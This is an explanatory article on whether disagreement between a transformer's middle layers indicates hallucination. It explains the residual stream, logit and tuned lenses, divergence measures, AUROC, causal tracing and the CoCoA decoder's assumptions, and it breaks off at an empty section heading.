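# Disagreement between a transformer's middle layers as a sign of hallucination

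## Layers, hidden states and hallucinations

A language model is a program that continues text. Nearly all current ones, including the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, which are neural networks that pass text through a stack of layers (26 in Google's small Gemma-2-2B, 96 in OpenAI's GPT-3) and then give a probability for every possible next word. Their output is usually fluent but sometimes false, and such false output is called hallucination. Readers often cannot spot it from the wording, so researchers have looked for warning signs inside the network. One proposed sign is that the middle layers disagree more when the output is false.

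To test that idea, researchers must decide which layers to compare, at which word to compare them, and what to count as false. Almost all the experiments use open-weight models with about 1 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which anyone can download and inspect. The largest commercial systems are mostly closed to outside researchers.

### From a prompt to a prediction

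Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", the model first splits the text into tokens. Common words are usually single tokens, and rarer ones are often split into pieces. If each word here is treated as one token, the prompt has five positions, from "The" at position 1 to "is" at position 5. The model then looks up each token in a table it learned in training to get a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

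Every layer then revises the vector at every position. A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer. Five tokens passing through 26 layers produce 130 hidden states, and any measure of layer disagreement is computed from these.

A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. At "is", several attention heads run in parallel. Each gives a weight to every position from 1 to 5, takes a weighted average of what those positions hold, and adds the result to the vector at "is". A head that puts most of its weight on "Australia" carries information about the country to the end of the prompt. Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "capital", in position 2, receives nothing from "Australia", in position 4.

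The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works at one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and shrinks the list back to the original length. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that each entry in the longer list can be pictured as a detector for some pattern in the incoming vector. The stronger the match, the more of that entry's fixed vector the MLP adds to its output.

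Neither part replaces the hidden state. Both add to it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output

Here h(l) is the hidden state at one position after layer l. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) uses this one-line form for the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The formula doesn't show that attention acts first, so the MLP reads the state with attention's contribution already added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). It also omits a step in which attention and the MLP each rescale what they read. With vectors of only two numbers, a layer might start from (0.2, −1.0), add (0.5, 0.1) from attention and (−0.1, 0.4) from the MLP, and pass on (0.6, −0.5).

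Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed this picture in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. When two layers "disagree", their hidden states are the running sum at two different depths. For example, the difference between the hidden states after layer 10 and after layer 20 is exactly the total of what layers 11 to 20 added.

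After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state at "is" by another learned table and gets one score for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If the vocabulary held only "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne", with scores of 3, 2 and 1, the probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The program then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities.

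### The state that writes a word and the state that reads it

To generate more than one word, the program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the process again. *Future Lens* (2023) describes this loop formally. "Canberra" is now at position 6. The vector there starts as the entry for "Canberra" and ends as a prediction of the next token, perhaps a full stop.

The network predicts "Canberra" from the state at "is" and takes it as input at the next position. Researchers can measure disagreement between layers at either position. At "is", the measurement covers the computation that selects the answer, while at "Canberra" it covers how the network processes an answer already in its input. When a tokenizer splits the name in two, the measurement at the first piece covers both, since the network processes "Can" and predicts "berra" there.

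Published detectors often use hidden states from the model's answer. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a study of hallucination types, uses those at the answer's last token. For question answering, *Between the Layers Lies the Truth* (Badash, Belinkov and Freiman, 2026) uses those at either the final generated token or the exact answer tokens. A result from one token position may not hold at another.

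The one-word offset also forces hidden states to change with depth. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) tracked this change with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer. In one Wikipedia sentence, Gemma-2-2B's states at the word "musical" decoded to "musical" through layer 20 and to "instrument", a guess at the next word, from layer 21 on. Across 1,000 samples of ordinary Wikipedia text, the switch from the current word to the next came around layer 17 of 26. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B made a similar switch at other depths. Turning one word into a prediction of the next takes a good deal of change between layers.

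A hidden state helps predict the next word, and it also stores context that later positions draw on through attention. Kim (2026) examined this in *Which State Should Prediction Read?* by training small models that split the two jobs. In the baseline, an ordinary 12-layer transformer, the states kept a readable record of the preceding token up to layer 10 and lost much of it in the last two layers. A number that compares whole vectors across layers therefore picks up changes in this stored context along with anything related to the truth of the answer.

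### What counts as a hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed as the models have changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Work on summarisation widened it to any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one. Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, it came to cover false statements about the world.

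These senses of hallucination can conflict. Liu and colleagues imagine a prompt that states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives. If a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, its answer contradicts the prompt but is true. A researcher in summarisation might call that answer a hallucination, while a researcher in question answering might not.

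Here, a hallucination means fluent output that is false or that the given source does not support, however confident the model appears. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is a hallucination because it is false. Prompting a model for Australia's capital without giving it a source tests factual recall. The model has to produce a fact stored in its weights, since it can't copy the answer from the prompt.

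Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, would reserve "hallucination" for wrong answers that express no doubt, because readers can tell that "I'm not sure, but maybe Sydney" may be wrong but get no such warning from a flat "Sydney". Their case for the distinction is good, but their own audit of 91 papers from five leading conferences found that only 35 per cent defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and that most reported a single error rate. The broad definition therefore fits the existing experiments better, provided that confidence is measured separately.

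### Truth against confidence

An answer's confidence can be judged by its wording or by the model's probabilities, and the two can give different results. Kim and colleagues use the wording and count an answer as confident if it expresses no doubt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes asking an open-source model for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, with a request to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts ("03-07", "15-06" and "01-01"). Each reply on its own looks like a plain statement of fact, so the inconsistency is visible only when the question is repeated.

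Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in the second sense using three quantities: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. To calculate semantic entropy, they sampled several answers, grouped them by meaning and measured how widely the answers spread across the groups. In the table below, "confidence" means probability, and the figures are invented for illustration.

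| | Confident | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "Canberra" at 95%, with every other token far behind | "Canberra" at 40%, "Sydney" close behind at 35% |
| **False** | "Sydney" at 95%, with every other token far behind | "Sydney" at 40%, "Canberra" close behind at 35% |

Hallucination concerns how the output relates to the world or to a source, while confidence concerns how the model spreads its probability. Models produce both hallucinated and non-hallucinated outputs with either high or low confidence. Simhi and colleagues found both confident false answers and hesitant correct ones in the models they tested.

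Detectors are needed most in the cell for confident, false answers. Unsure answers are easy to find because the model already computes its output probabilities, and a program can flag any answer below some cut-off. This rule flags the whole right-hand column, including the correct "Canberra", but misses the confident "Sydney". A detector that uses hidden states has to catch some of the errors this rule misses, or it adds computation with little benefit. Existing methods do not reliably catch them. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 hallucination methods on two models, the detectors among them gave higher scores to answers that openly expressed uncertainty than to confident errors.

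### Probes, false positives and AUROC

The most common way to look for truth in hidden states is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as correctness from them. A researcher asks the model a large set of questions, saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and position for each, and marks each answer right or wrong. A simple statistical model, often logistic regression, then learns a weight for every number in the hidden state so that the weighted sum separates right answers from wrong ones. The researcher tests the probe on questions that were not used to fit it. A raw disagreement score is instead calculated with a fixed formula and requires no labeled answers, although some detectors train a classifier on such scores.

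A probe on a model's hidden states can give a different answer from the model itself. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model assigned high probability to "yes" when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while the probe assigned higher probability to "no". On a set of true and false statements, GPT-J, an old 6-billion-parameter model, was correct 50.4 per cent of the time when asked directly, while the probe was correct 71.0 per cent of the time. On a set of yes-or-no questions from web searches, the probe was more accurate by less than one percentage point.

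This result does not show that the model "knew" better than it answered, because the probe had learned from many labelled examples and the model had seen none. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL, a smaller related model, on true question-and-answer pairs, asking it directly worked better than probing the original version on two of three datasets. A successful probe also does not show that the model itself uses the information the probe finds.

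Any detector, probe or not, gives each output a score, and someone must choose the score above which to raise a flag. A correct output that gets flagged is a false positive. Suppose that a detector scores five statements, with higher scores meaning greater suspicion:

| Statement | Status | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is Sydney | Hallucination | 0.9 |
| The capital of Turkey is Ankara | Correct | 0.6 |
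| The capital of Canada is Toronto | Hallucination | 0.4 |
| The capital of New Zealand is Wellington | Correct | 0.3 |
| The capital of France is Paris | Correct | 0.1 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector correctly flags Sydney, misses Toronto and wrongly flags Ankara. At 0.35, it also flags Toronto.

Results that depend on a threshold are hard to compare, so many studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random hallucination above a random correct output. The two hallucinations, Sydney and Toronto, and the three correct statements, Wellington, Paris and Ankara, make six pairs. Sydney ranks above all three correct statements, and Toronto ranks above Wellington and Paris but not Ankara. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking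 gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. Reversing this detector's scores would give an AUROC of 0.17, though the scores would still contain the same information.

A detector's usefulness depends on how common hallucinations are, which does not affect its AUROC. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are false, and at some threshold a detector flags 40 of them along with a tenth of the 950 correct answers. The 95 false positives would then make up about 70% of all flags.

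## The hypothesis and the ways of measuring disagreement

Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026) argue in one paragraph of the introduction to *Listen to the Layers* that disagreement between a model's middle layers is a sign of hallucination. They start from earlier studies that locate factual processing mainly in those layers. They reason that the representation there should be stable and consistent when a model recalls a fact successfully, and that there "must" be instability when recall fails and the model hallucinates. They say a program can measure this instability while the model is writing, and their Confusion and Consistency Aware decoder (CoCoA) uses the measurement to choose between candidate continuations.

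The paper does not list its premises, but the conclusion needs four:

1. Location: the model recalls facts in its middle layers.
2. Stability: successful recall leaves the representation steady in those layers, and failed recall leaves it unsteady.
3. Coverage: hallucinations mostly come from failed recall.
4. Attribution: the disagreement that a program measures mainly reflects recall and not something else.

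If all four hold, high disagreement between the middle layers marks an output as a probable hallucination.

The conclusion that disagreement between middle layers is a sign of hallucination can fail in several ways. If recall happens elsewhere, a program that scores the middle layers is measuring the wrong part of the network. If correct recall changes the hidden states as much as failed recall does, the score can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The conclusion is also about hallucinations in general, but a model that has learned a popular myth may recall it as smoothly as a fact, and the false answer would then get a low score. If awkward sentence structure also makes layers disagree, the program will make the opposite error and flag true sentences that are awkwardly written.

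### What the paper argues for and what it assumes

Subbalakshmi and colleagues give evidence only for the premise about where the model recalls facts, for which they cite five earlier studies. They also found that CoCoA did best on one benchmark when it scored layers 10 to 21 of Llama-3.1-8B instead of all 32. That comparison shows which layers are most useful to the decoder, but the model may recall facts in different layers.

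They introduce stability with the words "We posit" and do not test it separately. The closest they come is a statistical comparison of correct and hallucinated answers on Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison uses the decoder's whole score, which combines disagreement with the probability of the text, so a difference between the two groups could come largely from probability.

The researchers' only remark about which hallucinations the hypothesis covers is that hallucination probably occurs more often near the limit of what a model knows. The experiments go well beyond such cases and include Python programming problems and summaries of documents in the prompt, where the model can copy the facts it needs. TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, is an awkward case for the premise because a model that repeats a misconception has not obviously failed to recall anything. The combined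 score separated true from false answers less cleanly on TruthfulQA than on summaries of dialogues, which the researchers attribute partly to "deeply ingrained misconceptions".

The paper gives no argument for attributing disagreement between layers to hallucination. Hidden states also change as the network turns the current word into a prediction of the next one, and this can raise a disagreement score by an amount that depends on the formula.

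### ConMLDS and fMLDS

For Subbalakshmi and colleagues, the middle layers run from one third to two thirds of the way up the stack, rounded down. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, that means layers 10 to 21. The decoder scores spans, which are runs of one or more consecutive tokens. At each layer l, it averages the hidden states of the span's tokens into a single vector, H(l). The disagreement between layers a and b is the cosine distance between their averages:

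disagreement(a, b) = 1 − cos(H(a), H(b)), where cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The dot product u · v is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, so the distance runs from 0 to 2.

The consecutive middle layer disagreement score, ConMLDS, adds up the distances between neighbouring layers, from the first middle layer, m, to the last, n:

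ConMLDS = (1/N) × [disagreement(m, m+1) + … + disagreement(n−1, n)]

The relative middle layer disagreement score, fMLDS, compares every middle layer with the final layer of the network, L:

fMLDS = (1/N) × [disagreement(m, L) + … + disagreement(n, L)]

N is the number of middle layers in both formulas.

Suppose a tiny model has three middle layers and two-number vectors. For some span, the middle-layer averages are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the final-layer average is (1, 3). The table also gives the Euclidean, or straight-line, distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between matching entries.

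| Vectors compared | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.293 | 1 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 2) | 0.051 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and the final (1, 3) | 0.684 | 3 |
| (1, 1) and the final (1, 3) | 0.106 | 2 |
| (1, 2) and the final (1, 3) | 0.010 | 1 |

ConMLDS is (0.293 + 0.051) / 3, or 0.115. The paper's formula divides by the number of layers, but three layers have only two neighbouring pairs, so the average distance is 0.172. With 12 layers and 11 pairs, this lowers the score by only about 8 per cent. The effect matters more for comparing ranges of different widths, as Subbalakshmi and colleagues do. Over layers 14 to 16, the division alone makes the score a third lower than the average distance, which weakens the decoder's penalty. The example's fMLDS, calculated from unrounded distances, is 0.266.

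Every layer in the example adds the same vector, (0, 1), so the Euclidean distance is 1 at each step. The cosine distance falls from 0.293 to 0.051 because the same addition rotates a longer vector less, by 45 degrees the first time and about 18 the second. Cosine distance also ignores length, so a layer that changed (1, 1) to (2, 2) would score 0, although the Euclidean distance would be 1.41. The stability premise could refer to either kind of steadiness, and the middle layers in this example appear to settle down under cosine distance but not under Euclidean distance.

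ConMLDS and fMLDS can also conflict with each other. If all three middle-layer vectors are (1, 0) and the final one is (0, 1), ConMLDS is 0, because the middle vectors are identical, and fMLDS is 1. A high fMLDS can therefore come entirely from changes in later layers, although the stability premise concerns the middle ones. This could happen in practice with Gemma-2-2B, the 26-layer model whose states switch from the current word to the next at around layer 17. Under the one-third rule, its middle layers would be 8 to 17, so fMLDS would mostly compare states from before the switch with a state from after it, whether the answer was true or false.

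As written, both formulas use the hidden states at the span's own tokens. For the one-token span "Canberra", they leave out the state at "is", from which the network predicted the word.

### Measures that compare predictions

Researchers can also compare the words that two layers would predict. The logit lens gives a probability for every token at each layer, and a divergence reduces two such lists of probabilities, p and q, to one number. The most common is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

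KL(p ‖ q) = the sum, over all tokens v, of p(v) × log[p(v) / q(v)]

The KL divergence is 0 when the lists are identical and grows without limit as q's probability for a token that is likely under p approaches 0. Suppose that a middle layer gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" 50 per cent each and a later layer gives them 90 and 10 per cent. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 0.51 if the middle layer is p and 0.37 if the later layer is p. A KL score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which layer was p.

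The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence removes the dependence on order by comparing both lists with their average, m:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q) / 2

In the example, m gives "Canberra" 70 per cent and "Sydney" 30, and the JS divergence is 0.10 in either order. JS divergence never exceeds the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

These two measures ignore changes in a hidden state that don't affect the predicted words, which should include changes to some of the context that the state stores for later positions. They therefore match the idea of layers "disagreeing" about an answer more closely, but they still pick up differences in wording. If one layer favours "Canberra" and another favours "the", as in "the city of Canberra", the divergence between them is large even though both words could begin a true answer.

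Badash and colleagues use KL in another way, as the input to a classifier that predicts whether an answer is correct. They leave out the vocabulary and apply a softmax to the hidden state itself:

p(l) = softmax(h(l) / τ)

In Llama-3.1-8B, the softmax turns the 4,096 entries of the hidden state into 4,096 positive numbers that add up to 1. The temperature, τ, controls how much the largest entries dominate. This step only puts the vectors into a form that the KL formula accepts. The outputs are not probabilities of anything, because the entries of a hidden state don't correspond to events. The researchers then compute KL for every ordered pair of layers, which gives 1,024 numbers for a 32-layer model.

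With τ set to 1, the two steps between middle layers in the worked example score 0.111 and 0.120. Disagreement therefore rises slightly, whereas it fell under cosine distance and stayed level under Euclidean distance. With τ at 0.5, the scores are 0.328 and 0.434, so the temperature changes both their size and the gap between them. This measure also misses one kind of change, since adding the same number to every entry of a hidden state gives a score of 0.

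Using JS instead of KL made little difference to Badash and colleagues' classifier. They compared the two on seven combinations of model and dataset, using the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1. KL scored higher on five, by at most 0.004, and its largest shortfall was about 0.03. The comparison doesn't show whether replacing KL with cosine distance, which is computed from the raw vectors, would make a difference.

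### The logit lens and its errors

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, a post about OpenAI's language model GPT-2. The main examples use a 48-layer version. The very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. The next layers gave shallow guesses of roughly the right kind of word, and the middle layers often gave a fair guess at the next token, which later layers refined. For instance, after "model with 175", one earlier guess was "million" and the final prediction was a comma, while the text continued with "billion".

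In another of the post's examples, the prompt used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then began to repeat it. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but under the lens the word emerged only in the last few layers. A disagreement score comparing the middle layers with the final one would have been high even though the prediction was correct. The model was copying from its prompt, so the case doesn't count against the stability premise, but it does show that the layers can agree late without the model being wrong.

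The post is also an early example of how much the results depend on the reference layer. When KL was measured against the final prediction, GPT-2's states made a huge jump in the first layer and then approached the output smoothly. After comments from readers, nostalgebraist added plots that measured KL against the input instead, and these still showed the jump, but it was far smaller. The two sets of plots did not have to match, because KL is not a geometric distance.

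Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, wrote out what the logit lens leaves out. The scores that the model really gives to each token are

scores = W × norm[h(l) + everything that later layers add]

where norm is a rescaling step and W is the learned table that converts a final hidden state into scores. The logit lens sets the later additions to zero:

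lens scores = W × norm[h(l)]

Ordinary training fits W only to the final hidden states. *LLM Microscope* (2025), a study of what internal states reveal about correct answers, notes that W and the middle states are often mismatched.

A two-number example shows how the mismatch can look like disagreement. Suppose the final decoder reads the first entry of a hidden state as the score for "Canberra" and the second as the score for "Sydney". A middle layer holds (0, 3). A later layer always swaps the entries, which here means adding (3, −3), so the final state is (3, 0) and the model answers "Canberra". Because the swap always happens, the middle state already determined the answer but stored it in the other coordinate. Yet the logit lens gives "Sydney" a probability of 95 per cent at the middle layer, and the KL divergence between the two layers is 2.7. Measures that use no decoder have the same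 fault. The vectors (0, 3) and (3, 0) are at right angles, so their cosine distance is 1, which fMLDS would count as strong disagreement.

Real transformers do not rearrange their coordinates this drastically, and nostalgebraist suggested two reasons. Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so keeping the same coordinates is easier than changing them. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. But coordinates do drift across layers. Belrose and colleagues compared how the entries of hidden states vary together at different layers of Pythia 12B, an open 12-billion-parameter model. Even after they removed a few entries with very large values, the patterns were less similar the further apart the layers were.

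The logit lens fails on some older open models. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gives no sensible prediction before layer 21 in the passage that Belrose and colleagues display. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top word in more than half of the layers is often the input token rather than a plausible continuation.

Even where the lens works, it is biased towards some words, giving them more probability than the final layer does when averaged over a large body of text. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, this bias is about 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. For comparison, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a small and a large model from the same family, differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. The disagreement caused by this bias doesn't depend on the question and appears in true and false answers alike, so it can't help tell them apart.

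### The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, adjusts each hidden state before decoding it:

tuned lens scores = W × norm[A(l) h(l) + b(l)]

The matrix A(l) converts the coordinates of layer l into those of the final layer, and the vector b(l) approximates what later layers add on average. In the two-number example, A(l) would swap the entries back, and the lens would decode both layers as "Canberra". The researchers fit A(l) and b(l) separately for each layer by minimising the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction on ordinary text, which doesn't need to be labelled as true or false.

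On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the text better. An adjustment fitted to one layer of Pythia 12B usually worked on nearby layers with little loss, and the loss tended to be greater between layers whose states varied in less similar ways. This is consistent with coordinates drifting gradually with depth. It also suggests that changed coordinates should affect each comparison less in ConMLDS, which compares only neighbouring layers, than in fMLDS, which may compare layers half the network apart.

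A disagreement score based on the tuned lens has a different meaning, however. The lens is fitted at every layer to match the final prediction, which removes some disagreement by design. The remaining disagreement reflects the part of the final prediction that a fixed linear adjustment can't recover from the middle layer, possibly because the network still has to compute it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that the tuned lens misses information that aligns with the answer only after passing through a later MLP. A middle layer could therefore hold what the model needs for a correct answer and still appear to disagree.

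The extra fitting does not always help. *LatentLens* (2026) measured how often both lenses gave interpretable words for parts of a picture, using four pairings of a language model with an image encoder. The tuned lens did better on one pairing, by 1.8 percentage points, and worse on the other three. In one of the models, it helped in the early layers but fell by 31 to 44 points at layers 24 to 31. Image inputs differ greatly from factual questions, but the result is a reason to check the lens on each new kind of input before interpreting the disagreements it shows.

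In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic described another correction, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they work out how a small change in the hidden state would alter the final-layer states at that position and at later ones. Averaging this effect over a thousand prompts gives a matrix, J(l), and the lens decodes J(l) h(l) in the usual way. The Jacobian lens picks out words that the state makes the model more likely to write, now or later, whereas the tuned lens gives the best available guess at the next word. An outside assessment, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. Barez and colleagues put the most informative range in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, at roughly 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the layers.

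That wider reach makes the Jacobian lens a poor basis for a simple disagreement score. When the Anthropic researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens gave words such as "halfway" and "consciousness" before the last few layers. In those last layers, the readings switched to the next output word. The model counted correctly, and its layers held different words because they served different functions.

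## Where in the network facts are recalled

The location premise is that a language model recalls facts in its middle layers. The evidence for it comes mainly from experiments in which researchers damage part of a network's computation and check whether the model still answers correctly. Subbalakshmi and colleagues cite five studies for the premise. The oldest, from 2020, examined BERT, a model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides instead of writing from left to right. Another, from 2022, introduced causal tracing, a method that several later studies adopted.

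### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know which hidden states matter when GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". Even this short prompt produces several hundred hidden states. Causal tracing tests them by comparing three runs of the network:

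1. In the clean run, the network processes the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The program saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The network loses much of the information about which landmark the sentence concerns and will probably get the answer wrong.
3. In the restoration run, the program adds the same noise but overwrites one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with the version from the clean run. The later layers continue from there without further interference.

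If "Seattle" returns, the restored state carried information that the answer depends on. Two differences in probability measure this:

total effect = P(answer, clean) − P(answer, corrupted)

indirect effect = P(answer, one state restored) − P(answer, corrupted)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. If restoring one state raised the corrupted run's probability to 0.4 (an invented figure), that state's indirect effect would be 0.399, or 43 per cent of the total effect.

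Meng and colleagues repeated the procedure across tokens and layers and averaged the results over 1,000 factual statements. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the single state at layer 15 for the last token of the subject (the "le" of "Needle") recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. The large effects of states in the last layers at the end of the prompt were expected because the network makes its prediction there, but the effect at the subject, many layers earlier, was new.

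The restored state contains everything the first 15 layers added, so the peak at layer 15 doesn't mean layer 15 itself recalls the fact. To isolate the contributions of the MLPs and attention, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of each separately. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for the MLPs and 1.6 for attention.

They also restored hidden states while holding the later MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring a state from the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring one from a higher layer worked about as well as before. MLPs somewhere between those depths must therefore turn the subject's name into something needed to produce the answer. Holding attention to its corrupted outputs did not have this effect.

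Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP receives a representation of the subject and adds stored properties of it to the residual stream, where they accumulate until attention in higher layers copies them to the end of the prompt. To test this, they built Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which alters the weights of a single MLP so that the model gives a new, false answer, such as Paris for the Space Needle's location. Edits at layer 18 carried over best to rephrased prompts.

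The CoCoA decoder's one-third rule defines GPT-2 XL's middle layers as 16 to 32. The tracing peak is just below that range, and the best layer for editing is just inside it. This is reasonable support for the premise that facts are recalled in the middle layers, although both results are near the lower edge of the range.

### From the subject to the answer

A year later, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how information moves from the subject to the answer in GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J. Each model was tested on about 1,200 prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which it should complete with "Apple". In their account, MLPs first add many of the subject's attributes to the representation at the subject's last token. The relation ("is owned by") then reaches the final position of the prompt, where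 attention uses it to extract the right attribute from the subject.

The researchers established the order of these steps by blocking attention from the final position to chosen earlier tokens, setting the weights to zero over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other words cut it by 35 to 45 per cent, and this drop occurred at lower layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final position before information about the subject.

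To measure enrichment, they applied the logit lens to the last subject token and took the 50 highest-ranked words. They calculated the share of those words that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, for example, the top words for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Cancelling the MLPs' output in ten consecutive early layers cut the share at layer 40 by about 88 per cent, while cancelling attention's cut it by less than 30 per cent.

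To study extraction, the researchers decoded what each attention layer adds to the final position. In 68.2 per cent of GPT-2 XL's prompts, the top word in at least one layer was the model's eventual answer, compared with 31.3 per cent for MLPs. Attention did more than copy the subject's most prominent attribute, because the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the words decoded from the subject's own state. The researchers also found about 150 attention heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, whose weights themselves linked some subjects to their answers.

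In this account, recall runs through much of the network, from early layers at the subject to upper layers at the end of the prompt. GPT-2 XL's middle third overlaps with both stages but contains neither in full. The account is incomplete because, for about three in ten prompts, no attention layer had the answer as its top word, and because the logit lens is least reliable in the early layers where enrichment begins.

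GPT-2 and GPT-J date from 2019 and 2021, so these findings needed checking on newer models. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) partly checked them in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, using five models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. They trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last subject token to predict the first token of the answer. Probe accuracy rose through the middle layers and was highest roughly 50 to 80 per cent of the way through the network.

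They repeated the test on three of the models with T-REx, a set of facts drawn from Wikipedia and Wikidata, using only the facts each model could recall. At the best layer, about 75 per cent of the way up the network, the probes ranked the right token first in the whole vocabulary 53 to 55 per cent of the time. Always guessing the most common answer scored 14 to 18 per cent.

Newer models therefore also enrich the subject's representation gradually. However, the probes show only that the answer can be read at a given depth, and the network may have used the information several layers earlier.

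### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues treated ROME's success as confirmation of their tracing results, because edits generalised best at about the depth where tracing effects were largest. Both results were averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues tested whether the match holds for individual facts, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They traced each fact through the MLPs, restoring five adjacent layers at a time, and then edited it at nine layers. If tracing identifies where to edit a fact, edits should work better at the layers where that fact's tracing effect is large.

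They found almost no relationship between tracing effect and edit success. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

Part of the reason may be that ROME worked at almost every tested layer, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Edit success, measured as the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise, averaged more than 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Success then varied for more reasons than the choice of layer, and tracing still explained at most 3.2 per cent more of the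 variation.

These results undermine the use of edits to confirm where a model stores a fact. A successful edit at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL doesn't show that the fact was there before the edit. A strong enough addition to the residual stream at one layer may override what several others contribute. Hase and colleagues' explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

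The tracing results are not in doubt. Tracing shows where the network carries information during an ordinary run, while editing shows where someone can change the output. A program that measures layer disagreement also observes an ordinary run, so tracing is the relevant evidence for the premise about where facts are recalled.

Hase and colleagues also found that the layer where tracing located a fact varied widely between facts, which is a bigger problem for the premise. Tracing placed many of GPT-J's facts at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, well away from the early-to-middle layers where editing methods usually operate. The one-third rule would score layers 9 to 18 of GPT-J, which would cover the site of recall fully for some facts, partly for others, and not at all for those in the first few layers.

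### Differences between model families

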